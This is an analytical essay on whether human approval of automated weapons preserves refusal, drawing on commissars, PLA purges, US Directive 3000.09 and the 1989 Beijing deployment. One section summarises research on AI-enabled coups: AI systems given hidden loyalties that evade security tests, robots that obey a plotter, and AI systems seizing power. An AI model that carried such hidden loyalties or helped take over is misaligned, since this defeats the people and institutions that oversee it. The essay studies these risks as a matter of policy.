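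Zhang Youxia, by contrast, was a line commander and one of the few senior Chinese officers with combat experience. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) says he was long seen as Xi's closest military ally. The party accused him and Liu of corruption, forming cliques and being "disloyal and dishonest to the party". According to Xinhua's Chinese-language announcement, they also took huge sums for helping other people win promotion. In January the PLA's newspaper had also accused them of trampling on the chairman responsibility system, but the September announcement did not include that charge.

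No outsider can test these accusations. The same announcement says that the CMC's executive meeting considered the two men's punishment before sending it to the Politburo. With Zhang and Liu gone, that meeting almost certainly had no more than two members. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports only that the Politburo deliberated and approved.

On 29 October 2026 the party elected Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. According to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), he and Xi are the only members of the Central Military Commission, China's supreme military body, and this still appears to be the case in December. The only general left on the commission made his career in political work and discipline inspection, not as a field commander.

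### What the purges say about control

One could reply that a ruler who really controlled these seats would not have to keep emptying them. Xi's family had known Zhang Youxia's for decades, and Xi kept Zhang on in 2022 although Zhang was past the usual retirement age. Xi also promoted Miao and He Weidong. If the charges are true, the people Xi trusted most spent years building factions and selling promotions, and he either didn't notice or didn't stop them. If they are false, he presumably found these men threatening for some other reason, which also suggests that they had power of their own.

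The reply is right about appointments. Xi cannot know the thousands of officers who sit on party committees, so he relies on people like Miao and Zhang to choose them. A brigade commissar who bought his post owes it to whoever sold it to him. Saying that the ruler appoints the approver is therefore a simplification, and may be a serious one in a corrupt army.

But a ruler who is bad at picking loyal people can still be very good at removing those who defy him, and the second ability matters more to an approver who is thinking of refusing. The evidence so far suggests that the purged Chinese officers used their freedom to enrich themselves and their friends, and nobody has shown that they used it to stop an operation. Some analysts have speculated that Zhang resisted Xi's timetable for being ready to fight over Taiwan. If he did, he came closer than anyone else in this period to constraining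 Xi, and he lost his post for it.

The Soviet purge is weaker support for the reply. If the thesis on the Red Army is right that there was no real military conspiracy, Stalin's suspicions were largely imaginary, and the number of people he shot is evidence of how frightened he was rather than how independent they were.

Even in the Soviet Union, punishment for refusal was not always swift or severe. In June 1962 Lieutenant General Matvei Shaposhnikov, a deputy district commander, declined to send tanks against striking workers in Novocherkassk. He kept his post for about four years before the authorities forced him out of the army and then the party. His refusal may have spared some lives, but no rule made his consent necessary, and other troops opened fire in the town and killed more than twenty people.

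It is harder to say how China's purges have changed the chance that an order would fail. They have surely made officers more afraid to refuse. But they have also removed officers who could have replaced a colleague who refused, and a ruler gets the 4% failure rate only if a willing second officer is available. AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals* (2026) reports that Xi promoted two officers to general in July 2026, one of them to head military discipline inspection. In August, CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found that acting or unconfirmed officers still appeared to hold many senior posts. An acting commissar who hopes to be confirmed is unlikely to refuse to sign an order.

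## Who approves automated weapons, and who appoints them

Approving an automated weapon can mean allowing the armed forces to have that type of weapon, allowing its use in a particular operation, or allowing a single attack with it. In the United States, different people make these decisions, and some automated weapons can attack without anyone approving the individual attack.

The American rules are public. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update by early September. In mid-August the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 text without changes. This section describes the offices and exemptions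 in that text, which a later revision may have changed.

### One drone, three decisions

Suppose the US Navy wants a drone that can circle over an area for two hours, look for air-defence radars and dive on any it finds. The directive requires three senior officials to approve the drone before formal development, and three to approve it again before it enters service. At each stage, any one of the three officials can block it.

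Two years later the president orders strikes on another country's air defences. The order goes through the defence secretary to the commander of US forces in the region, who decides to use the drones. None of the officials who approved the drone has to agree, and an official who thinks the war is a mistake cannot use his seat on the review to stop it. The regional commander can decline to use the drones, but he cannot stop another command from using them.

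A crew launches a drone, and an hour later it finds a radar parked beside a clinic. The drone will attack without anyone's approval unless someone stops it. An operator supervising the drone may be able to call off the attack, but only if he notices the clinic in time.

| Decision | Who makes it | What a refusal stops |
|---|---|---|
| Fielding a type of weapon | Three senior officials | All operational use, unless the deputy defence secretary waives the review |
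| Starting an operation with it | President, defence secretary and regional commander | Its use in that operation |
| Making a single attack | An operator, if the weapon needs one to select targets; otherwise nobody | That attack |

The officials who approve a weapon do have some influence over later operations, because they approve it for certain missions, surroundings and targets. If the regional commander wanted to send the drones after lorries in a city, the change would probably be large enough to need a new review. A system must also be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. But the directive relies on the commander, who has the strongest reason to stretch the approval, to keep within it.

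### What the reviewers check

Before formal development, the reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and Joint Staff officers supports the reviewers.

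The reviewers check that the weapon attacks only within the time and area its users intended, and that it stops or asks an operator if it can't. They also look at safety, cybersecurity, test results, training and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly when it goes wrong. Most of these checks test whether the weapon does what its users want. The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which are mainly attacks on people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to target. If a commander deliberately ordered a cruel attack and the weapon carried it out precisely, the weapon would have worked properly by this standard. The reviewers also need a legal review of the weapon, but it takes place before anyone knows how a particular commander will use it.

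Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against equipment;
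- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is probably the most important. Software may find, identify and rank targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack. The operator can select a particular formation of tanks, but not simply a model of tank. An officer who accepts hundreds of the software's suggestions a day would meet this requirement, even with only a few seconds for each. Critics raised a similar concern at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the whole "kill chain" as a weapon system in its own right.

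The military service that wants a weapon is also the first to judge whether the weapon needs the senior review. It can ask the working group for advice but does not have to. If the service wrongly classes the weapon as exempt, the three officials may never see it.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewers asks. The directive does not define urgent need or set a time limit on waivers. The services must still have lawyers review the weapon, because the waiver does not cover the part of the directive that requires legal review. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous.

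It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the review, which it created in 2012. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it (Breaking Defense, 2023). When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the revised process, the Pentagon would not say whether any weapon had undergone it. Congress has since demanded a report on approvals and deployments. The review may still have had an effect, because a company that wanted to avoid it could design a weapon so that an operator had to select the targets.

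### Who appoints the reviewers

The president chooses all four reviewers and the deputy secretary who can waive the review. The Senate must confirm them, so it can reject a nominee it considers reckless or incompetent. But it cannot protect an official who later refuses something the president wants, because the president can dismiss the civilians at any time and remove the vice chairman from his post. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the vice chairman's superior, General Charles Q. Brown, less than halfway through a four-year term as chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The president also appoints the regional commanders, with the Senate's consent. The operator is assigned through an ordinary military posting and answers to his commander.

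If the president wants a weapon, three vetoes held by his own appointees probably restrain him little more than one would, as the absorption rule predicts. The reviewers may be more useful for catching mistakes, because they have separate staffs with different expertise. A test engineer may find a fault that neither a policy official nor a general would notice.

The review is also required only by departmental policy, which a deputy secretary approved and a successor can rewrite. The defence secretary has to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days and explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service, but he does not need their consent.

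The Pentagon is meanwhile giving more authority over these weapons to people who report directly to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. In July 2026 he created a post for a manager of unmanned systems who reports directly to him (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is supposed to build unmanned weapons quickly and have some of the powers of a military service. It might therefore sponsor a weapon, decide whether that weapon needs the senior review and later use it in combat. US Special Operations Command already combines these roles, but the new command could do so for many more automated weapons.

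### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define "appropriate". The phrase cannot mean that a person must approve each attack, because the directive also lets officials approve weapons that select and attack targets on their own. In a 2018 paper for international talks, the US government explained that the phrase did not require manual control of the weapon and that the right level of judgment would vary.

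A commander can therefore exercise his judgement before the launch, by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. The radar-hunting drone would meet this standard if he understood how it worked and had good reasons to think it would find only radars in that area. It would have to refer back to a person only if it could not finish an attack within the limits he had set, and even then it could break off the attack instead.

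The directive lets the reviewers decide how much human involvement each weapon needs, and there are good reasons for some flexibility. A ship's defences may have seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and the crew could die if an officer had to approve every shot. This argument is weaker for a drone that searches for two hours, because somebody could often look at the target before the drone attacks.

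Members of Congress worried that the 2026 update would reduce that involvement. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision and asked how he would limit those risks if the revision restricted human judgement or shortened testing. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force. However, a commander can be responsible for a weapon without approving each attack, and can answer for a strike he learned about only afterwards.

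People also disagree about which weapons the rules should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants to update the existing definitions rather than replace them.

### A company's refusal

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions".

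The June order that required the new directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also covers this kind of refusal. It tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. It repeatedly stresses the chain of command, which it traces to the democratic process. Democratic accountability is the best argument against a company's veto, since voters can remove a president but not a supplier's executives. But Anthropic was the only party in this dispute whose consent the president could not secure by appointing someone else, and the memorandum is meant to make that consent unnecessary.

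### China's published rules

China publishes much less about who approves its automated weapons. In its October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan, the Communist Party called for both its absolute leadership over the army and faster development of unmanned and "intelligent" forces. Writers in the PLA's press have argued that AI should assist commanders rather than replace them. Neither position settles whether a commissar or party committee must agree before a unit activates an automated weapon.

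The Central Military Commission controls weapons development, and its chairman, Xi Jinping, has the final say, so nobody can veto his decisions at that level. Under the general rules on party committees, a brigade's committee would probably vote on a planned attack that used automated weapons, as it would on other major plans. It would not vote on each target. A commander can already act without the committee when there is no time for a meeting, and a machine choosing targets within seconds would leave even less time. The commissar could therefore influence the plan but would probably have no say once the weapons were active.

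This is an inference from published doctrine. None of the accounts of the PLA cited here describes a real committee deciding whether to use an automated weapon, and officers may handle such decisions differently in practice.

China's diplomatic statements also leave it considerable freedom to automate weapons. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them very narrowly. A weapon had to be free of human control throughout its mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in its effects and able to evolve beyond what people expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, and one that could be switched off would fall outside the definition. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which in China would in effect mean control by Xi.

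### The international talks

Governments have discussed automated weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block an agreement. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding principles. Under these principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and armed forces should operate automated weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.

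Lethal autonomous weapons still had no agreed definition in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, although a growing number of states wanted to regulate or ban them. The negotiators' 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and included limits on targets, duration and area. Their mandate ran until the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

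The draft did not specify who the human must be. It did not require anyone besides the commander who wanted the attack, or specify who should appoint that second person and whether the government could dismiss him for refusing. A government could meet such a standard with a junior operator, a general or a party committee. The 2019 principles point towards people inside the chain of command, all of whom answer to the leader who ordered the operation.

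## Does the comparison with commissars hold?

If the only requirement is that a human approves the use of automated weapons, a government can give the job to someone it can dismiss. The history of commissars suggests that such a person would rarely stop force that the government wanted to use. The argument has five premises:

1. Rulers chose the commissars who approved their armies' orders, and could dismiss them.
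2. Commissars were better at blocking force against the ruler than force that the ruler wanted.
3. Much of the restraint that did occur came from people who had to carry out the orders.
4. Automated weapons reduce the number of such people.
5. The authority that wants to use force may also appoint the people who approve automated weapons.

Requiring human approval therefore does not by itself preserve the possibility of refusal. Approval may still be useful for other purposes, and a better-designed rule might preserve refusal. Premises 3 and 4 explain why this conclusion matters. If soldiers still had to carry out every attack, a weak approver would matter little, because the soldiers could refuse.

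### Did rulers control their commissars?

Rulers appointed commissars, but appointment did not always make political officers obedient. Sablin led a mutiny, and Zhang Mingchun, the commissar of the 28th Group Army, helped to stall a convoy at Muxidi. Both were punished, but only after they had acted. The threat of dismissal restrains an approver only if he expects the ruler to stay in power long enough to dismiss him. Officers had much more reason to doubt that in Moscow in August 1991 than in Beijing in 1989. The first premise is therefore strong when the leadership is united and weaker when it is split.

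The second premise rests on statistical studies for coups, but on only a few cases for force that the ruler wanted. Commissars may also have restrained commanders who expected a refusal. They are much less likely to have restrained the ruler in this way, since he could easily replace them and had little reason to adjust his orders to suit them.

A defender of commissars could say that this premise leaves out the violence nobody orders, which political officers may well have reduced. If they did, it was probably by teaching soldiers rather than by signing orders. That teaching has no obvious equivalent for an automated weapon. A drone does not loot or take revenge, and it cannot be taught what the war is for. Engineers can limit what it attacks, and a commander can limit where it flies, but neither job requires a second approver.

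### Soldiers who refuse and soldiers who panic

Soldiers do not reliably show restraint. Most obey orders to use force, as the army did when it cleared Tiananmen Square. Some also panic and use force that nobody ordered, as men of the 38th Group Army may have done. An unmanned vehicle has nobody inside to panic when a crowd throws bricks, and its owner can set it to hold fire even if it is destroyed. Replacing soldiers with machines could therefore save lives.

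This objection is right about panic, but it assumes a ruler who wants restraint. Soldiers sometimes use more force than their ruler wants and sometimes less. Machines that work properly bring the level of force closer to what he wants. This helps the public if he is cautious, but if he is ruthless, it removes the protection they had when soldiers held back.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode people's influence over their institutions, describes two ways security forces keep a government tied to its people. They can overthrow it or let others do so, and they can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both checks. Commissars existed to prevent the first, so a ruler with obedient machines would get much of what commissars provided without having to trust them.

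### The Forethought report and its critics

The most detailed case for premise 4 comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research institute Forethought. They ask how one person or a small group could seize power using AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They think this could happen even in an established democracy, and they describe three dangers:

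- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems, which would then pass it on to the systems they helped to design.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into an existing automated army.

The first danger is the most relevant to refusal. The paper points out that even dictators need other people to fight, administer and work for them, and that AI could remove that need. Strikes would lose their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and a new ruler could replace even the people who had helped him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise warns that a dictator could build a police force and army of drones and robots to suppress uprisings, and that a group outside the government might build an automated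 army from scratch.

Hidden loyalties would be a problem for the ruler too. In a fictional example set in 2030, the head of an American government AI project secretly makes its systems loyal to himself. Security tests miss this, and the armed forces buy drones and tanks that obey him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House and the generals cannot override them. Political officers were good at detecting coups because a plotter had to recruit many units, each with someone watching, but the plotter in this example recruits almost nobody. Rulers therefore have a selfish reason to want inspectors who can examine the machines and do not depend on the people who built them.

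One reader of the report suggested on the forum LessWrong that in a cynical world, preventing AI-enabled coups would mean "installing your own allies" to supervise the AI companies, though he said he did not really endorse the idea. Trotsky solved his problem with the tsarist officers in much the same way. Someone replied that a leader would do better to cooperate with others against all coups, since his allies might betray him. This is sensible advice, but many rulers have not followed it. Another reader worried that hackers might impersonate an authorised person or alter a system's training.

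A third objection was that a human coup might be less bad than AI systems seizing power for themselves. If it were only a tenth as bad, and made an AI takeover less likely, preventing human coups could do more harm than good. Defenders of the report agreed that every safeguard needs checking for this effect, but doubted that reducing one danger usually increases the other. Someone staging a coup against most of the population would have to trust his AI systems and could not easily use people to keep them in check, so he might make it easier for them to take power.

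### Who is left to refuse?

Both sides in Ukraine have already used fully autonomous drones that killed people, but automated forces still need human workers. *War by Other Means*, an essay in Palladium's newsletter, predicts that machines will do more of the fighting while humans move into maintenance, refinement and training. These technicians could refuse to work, and if a force depended on a few specialists, they might be hard to replace.

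But a technician usually works too early to know what he would be refusing. He may charge a drone's battery on Monday without knowing that the drone will attack a crowd on Thursday. The soldiers of the 28th Group Army began to waver when residents showed them bloodstained clothes, but a technician in a depot does not meet the residents.

A stronger objection is that the machines might refuse. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment that gave eight language models 322 prompts asking for help in violating the laws of war. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts. But these models are now old, and the requests were undisguised, so the result is little guide to how a current model would respond to a disguised one. The paper itself describes the models' ability to refuse as fragile. A targeting program also might not contain a language model.

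The owner of a machine can also change its rules. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, the company asks Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines a task. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), the constitution compares Claude's right to refuse to that of a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters, but it does not govern the version the company supplied to the military. A contract set the limits on that version. By several accounts, US forces were still using Claude to help identify targets during the March 2026 strikes on Iran, after a government-wide ban, because it was too deeply built into their classified systems to remove quickly.

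Even if a machine followed its rules, its refusal would be easy to overcome. Xu Feng's supposedly broken radio hid his refusal from his superiors, whereas Xu Qinxian refused openly and was easy to work around. Anthropic asks Claude to be open about refusing and not to do a task badly while pretending to try. This is sensible, because an army whose weapons secretly chose which orders to follow would be very dangerous, but openness makes a machine's refusal more like Xu Qinxian's than Xu Feng's. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) goes further and assumes that the person who gave an order should be able to override the machine's objection.

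Premise 4 is therefore likely to hold for any government that wants it to. Competition makes this more likely because military leaders will conclude that AI is faster and perhaps cheaper than people, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues. The paper suggests that countries might be wise to insist that their adversaries keep humans in control, and asks whether military AI could leave room for human disobedience.

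### Elections, courts and military lawyers

Premise 5 is true of most governments, including elected ones, but it may be harmless in a democracy. Voters can remove a president, legislatures can refuse him money, and judges can rule against him. If an elected leader could not appoint the people who approve weapons, someone unelected would have a veto over defence. Officers also swear loyalty to the constitution rather than to the president. *Donald Trump Has Never Understood the Military*, an opinion article in The Nation, argues that a president who wanted to use the armed forces to rule at home would need commanders in every service to go along with him.

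The Nation's argument is sound for an army made up of people, but automation could remove the protection that comes from needing so many commanders. Elections also come too late for the people a government kills before the vote, and they are little use against a leader who uses force to avoid losing one.

Courts can act sooner, and American federal judges have lifetime appointments. But judges are reluctant to stop a military operation. In July 1973 a district judge ruled that the American bombing of Cambodia was unconstitutional and ordered it to end. An appeals court suspended the order before it took effect. On 4 August Justice William O. Douglas of the Supreme Court restored the order, and his colleagues overruled him the same day. The bombing ended on 15 August because Congress, after years of war, had forbidden spending on it beyond that date.

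Military lawyers are much closer to operations, and they do restrain commanders. In *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law*, Maurer (2025), a retired army lawyer, explains that the lawyers on an American division's staff review its orders before they go out. He compares two situations. In the first, the commander of the 82nd Airborne Division considers using her troops to help build a public park, and her lawyers tell her whether this would be legal. In the second, she receives an order from above to send armed soldiers on patrol with local police. Her senior lawyer can ask the lawyers at higher headquarters whether the order is sound, and they can urge whoever issued it to change it. But he cannot advise her on whether to disobey, because he represents the Department of Defense rather than her, and his advice might help her commit a crime. Military defence lawyers cannot advise her either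 until someone has begun proceedings against her.

Military lawyers therefore restrain the person who writes an order much better than they help the person who receives it. If the order comes from the president, the lawyers who matter are those nearest him. Lawyers can only advise, and a commander can override them, as a speaker in Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026) points out. Maurer notes that no law requires lawyers to be in operational headquarters, so a defence secretary could remove them by directive.

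Only custom gave the most senior military lawyers some security in their posts. New administrations did not normally replace them, according to Duke University's *Is independent, nonpartisan legal advice from military lawyers on the chopping block?* (2025). In February 2025 Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the army and the air force. He said he did not want them to be "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief" (Military.com, *'People Are Very Scared'*, 2025). The army's top lawyer, Joseph Berger, had earlier raised constitutional concerns about using the National Guard for immigration enforcement, according to a CNN report relayed by Dawn in *Under gung-ho Hegseth, Pentagon eschews legal guardrails*. Two military lawyers told CNN, in a report carried by ABC17 News, that they had become nervous about giving independent opinions because they might lose their jobs.

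Hegseth also has a case, because a commander who waits days for legal advice may miss a target or leave troops in danger. In remarks published by Joint Base San Antonio, he said commanders needed independent advice that "enables decisive action, not endless process or turf wars". But advice can be both quick and independent, and dismissing an adviser who raises objections makes the next one less likely to object without making the advice any faster.

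A democracy therefore does constrain its leader, but through judges, legislators and many separate commanders rather than through the approvers he appoints. Despite the objection, premise 5 still holds in a weaker form: an approver whom the president can dismiss adds little to these constraints and cannot replace them if automation weakens them.

### What a loyal approver is good for

Suppose a colonel at a drone base decides, without orders, to attack the capital. An approver who is loyal to the government will refuse, and almost everyone will be glad. Automation makes this kind of approval more valuable, because a rogue colonel with a regiment has to persuade or deceive hundreds of soldiers, while one with drones may only need access to the controls.

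A loyal approver can also catch a machine's mistakes, because the ruler does not want to strike the wrong target. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He doubted that a real attack would begin with so few missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch. To judge correctly, Petrov needed time to think and a source of information other than the faulty satellites, but he did not need to be independent of the Soviet leadership.

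*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) cites research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, and warns that time pressure may make human oversight of military AI more formal than meaningful.

### The order of 18 May 1989 with automated forces

Xu Qinxian's notes from the 1989 briefing, which the prosecutor read at his trial, mentioned 50,000 troops. Suppose the PLA had replaced those troops with armed drones and unmanned armoured vehicles run by a few hundred technicians. The leaders and officers would be the same people. The machines would stay in their depots until everyone whose approval the system required had entered a code, and would then carry out the order as given.

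If Xu is the only approver, he refuses on the afternoon of 18 May. The leadership decides that night to remove him, as it really did. His successor enters the code the next morning, and the machines still reach Beijing by the 20 May deadline.

If the machines also needed the approval of Wang Fuyi, Xu's political commissar, he would probably enter his code, since he passed on the real order. Xu's refusal would still hold until the leadership persuaded or replaced him, which would take about as long as before. If both men refused, the leadership would have to fill two posts instead of one.

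In the last version, the machines also need the approval of someone appointed by the National People's Congress, whom the military leadership cannot dismiss. Xu had suggested that the Congress could discuss the deployment. If this approver refuses, Deng has to win over the Congress or do without the machines. He might have won it over fairly soon, because in a one-party state the body that appoints the approver may not stay independent for long. Wan Li, the chairman of the Congress's standing committee, was in North America in mid-May, and some protesters hoped he would call an emergency session. He flew back to Shanghai and on 27 May came out in support of martial law.

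| Who must approve | What the leadership does after a refusal | Likely delay | Who can still refuse on the night of 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Replaces him | Less than a day | Technicians and operators |
| Xu and Wang | Persuades or replaces whoever refuses | About a day | Technicians and operators |
| Xu, Wang and an approver appointed by the Congress | Wins over the Congress or sends soldiers | Perhaps nine days for the machines | The soldiers, if it sends them |

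The separate approver could be useful even if he did not stop the crackdown. By blocking the machines, he would force the leadership to rely on soldiers, some of whom could stall, lose their way or abandon their vehicles. That still might not have saved the protesters, because the real leadership relied on soldiers and enough of them obeyed.

What would happen in the streets is the least certain part. On 20 May 1989 residents stopped the army partly by standing in front of it. A bus parked across a road can stop an unmanned vehicle too. But someone would have to decide what the vehicle should do when people blocked its way, and a leader who prefers vague orders might not want to put that decision in writing. He would not have to if the software could interpret vague orders, as current AI agents often can.

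### Six conditions for a real veto

An approver meant to stop a ruler from using force would need more than the authority to sign orders. The history and the 1989 example suggest six conditions, all of which have drawbacks.

The approver needs to be appointed by a body that the ruler does not control, such as a legislature or a court. This arrangement can cause deadlock, and voters may not know whom to blame when the approver blocks an operation that would have saved lives. A company would be a worse appointer still. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* objects to letting decisions about AI targeting depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

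Secure tenure for the approver matters as much as appointment, since the ruler could otherwise dismiss the person once appointed. A fixed term would help, with removal only by the appointing body. These protections would also make it hard to remove an incompetent or stubborn approver. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (2026) similarly recommends that Congress insulate military lawyers from improper political pressure.

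To have information independent of the commander's reports, the approver would need his own staff, access to raw sensor data, and perhaps access to witnesses. The Civil War commissar could count only on seeing the reports. Checking takes time, and the more people know about an operation, the more likely it is to leak.

A refusal achieves little if the ruler can take the same order to somebody else. Deputies should be able to take over when the approver is dead, ill or out of reach, but not when he has refused. The same separate authority that appoints the approver should appoint them. Someone would have to establish quickly whether an approver was really out of reach. An enemy could also stop the weapons being used by killing the few people who could approve them.

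Emergencies, such as an incoming missile, need an exception to the approval requirement. A narrow exception might cover only defence against an attack already under way, last a few hours, and require a report to the approver afterwards. Some real emergencies would fall outside it. But if the exception covered anything a leader called urgent, Deng could have used it in 1989. Neither the PLA's rule for crises nor the Pentagon's waiver for "urgent military need" sets a clear limit.

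Finally, the refusal has to stop the weapon. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an autonomous system may act while out of contact or faster than a commander can intervene. The approval would therefore have to come before launch, cover a limited area and time, and expire unless the approver renewed it. A weapon that stops when it loses contact is safer, but an enemy can disable it by jamming the signal. The lock that enforces the approval also has to withstand hackers and the ruler's own engineers.

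These drawbacks are most serious in a war against another army, when minutes can matter and the enemy is trying to cut communications. They are much less serious when a government wants to use automated weapons against its own citizens. In 1989 the Chinese leadership gave the 38th Group Army two days to reach Beijing, nobody was jamming its radios, and the foreseeable harm from waiting was small compared with the harm from going in. Requiring a separately appointed approver for domestic use would therefore cause relatively little harmful delay, and it would guard against the case in which the ruler has the most reason to avoid relying on soldiers who might refuse.
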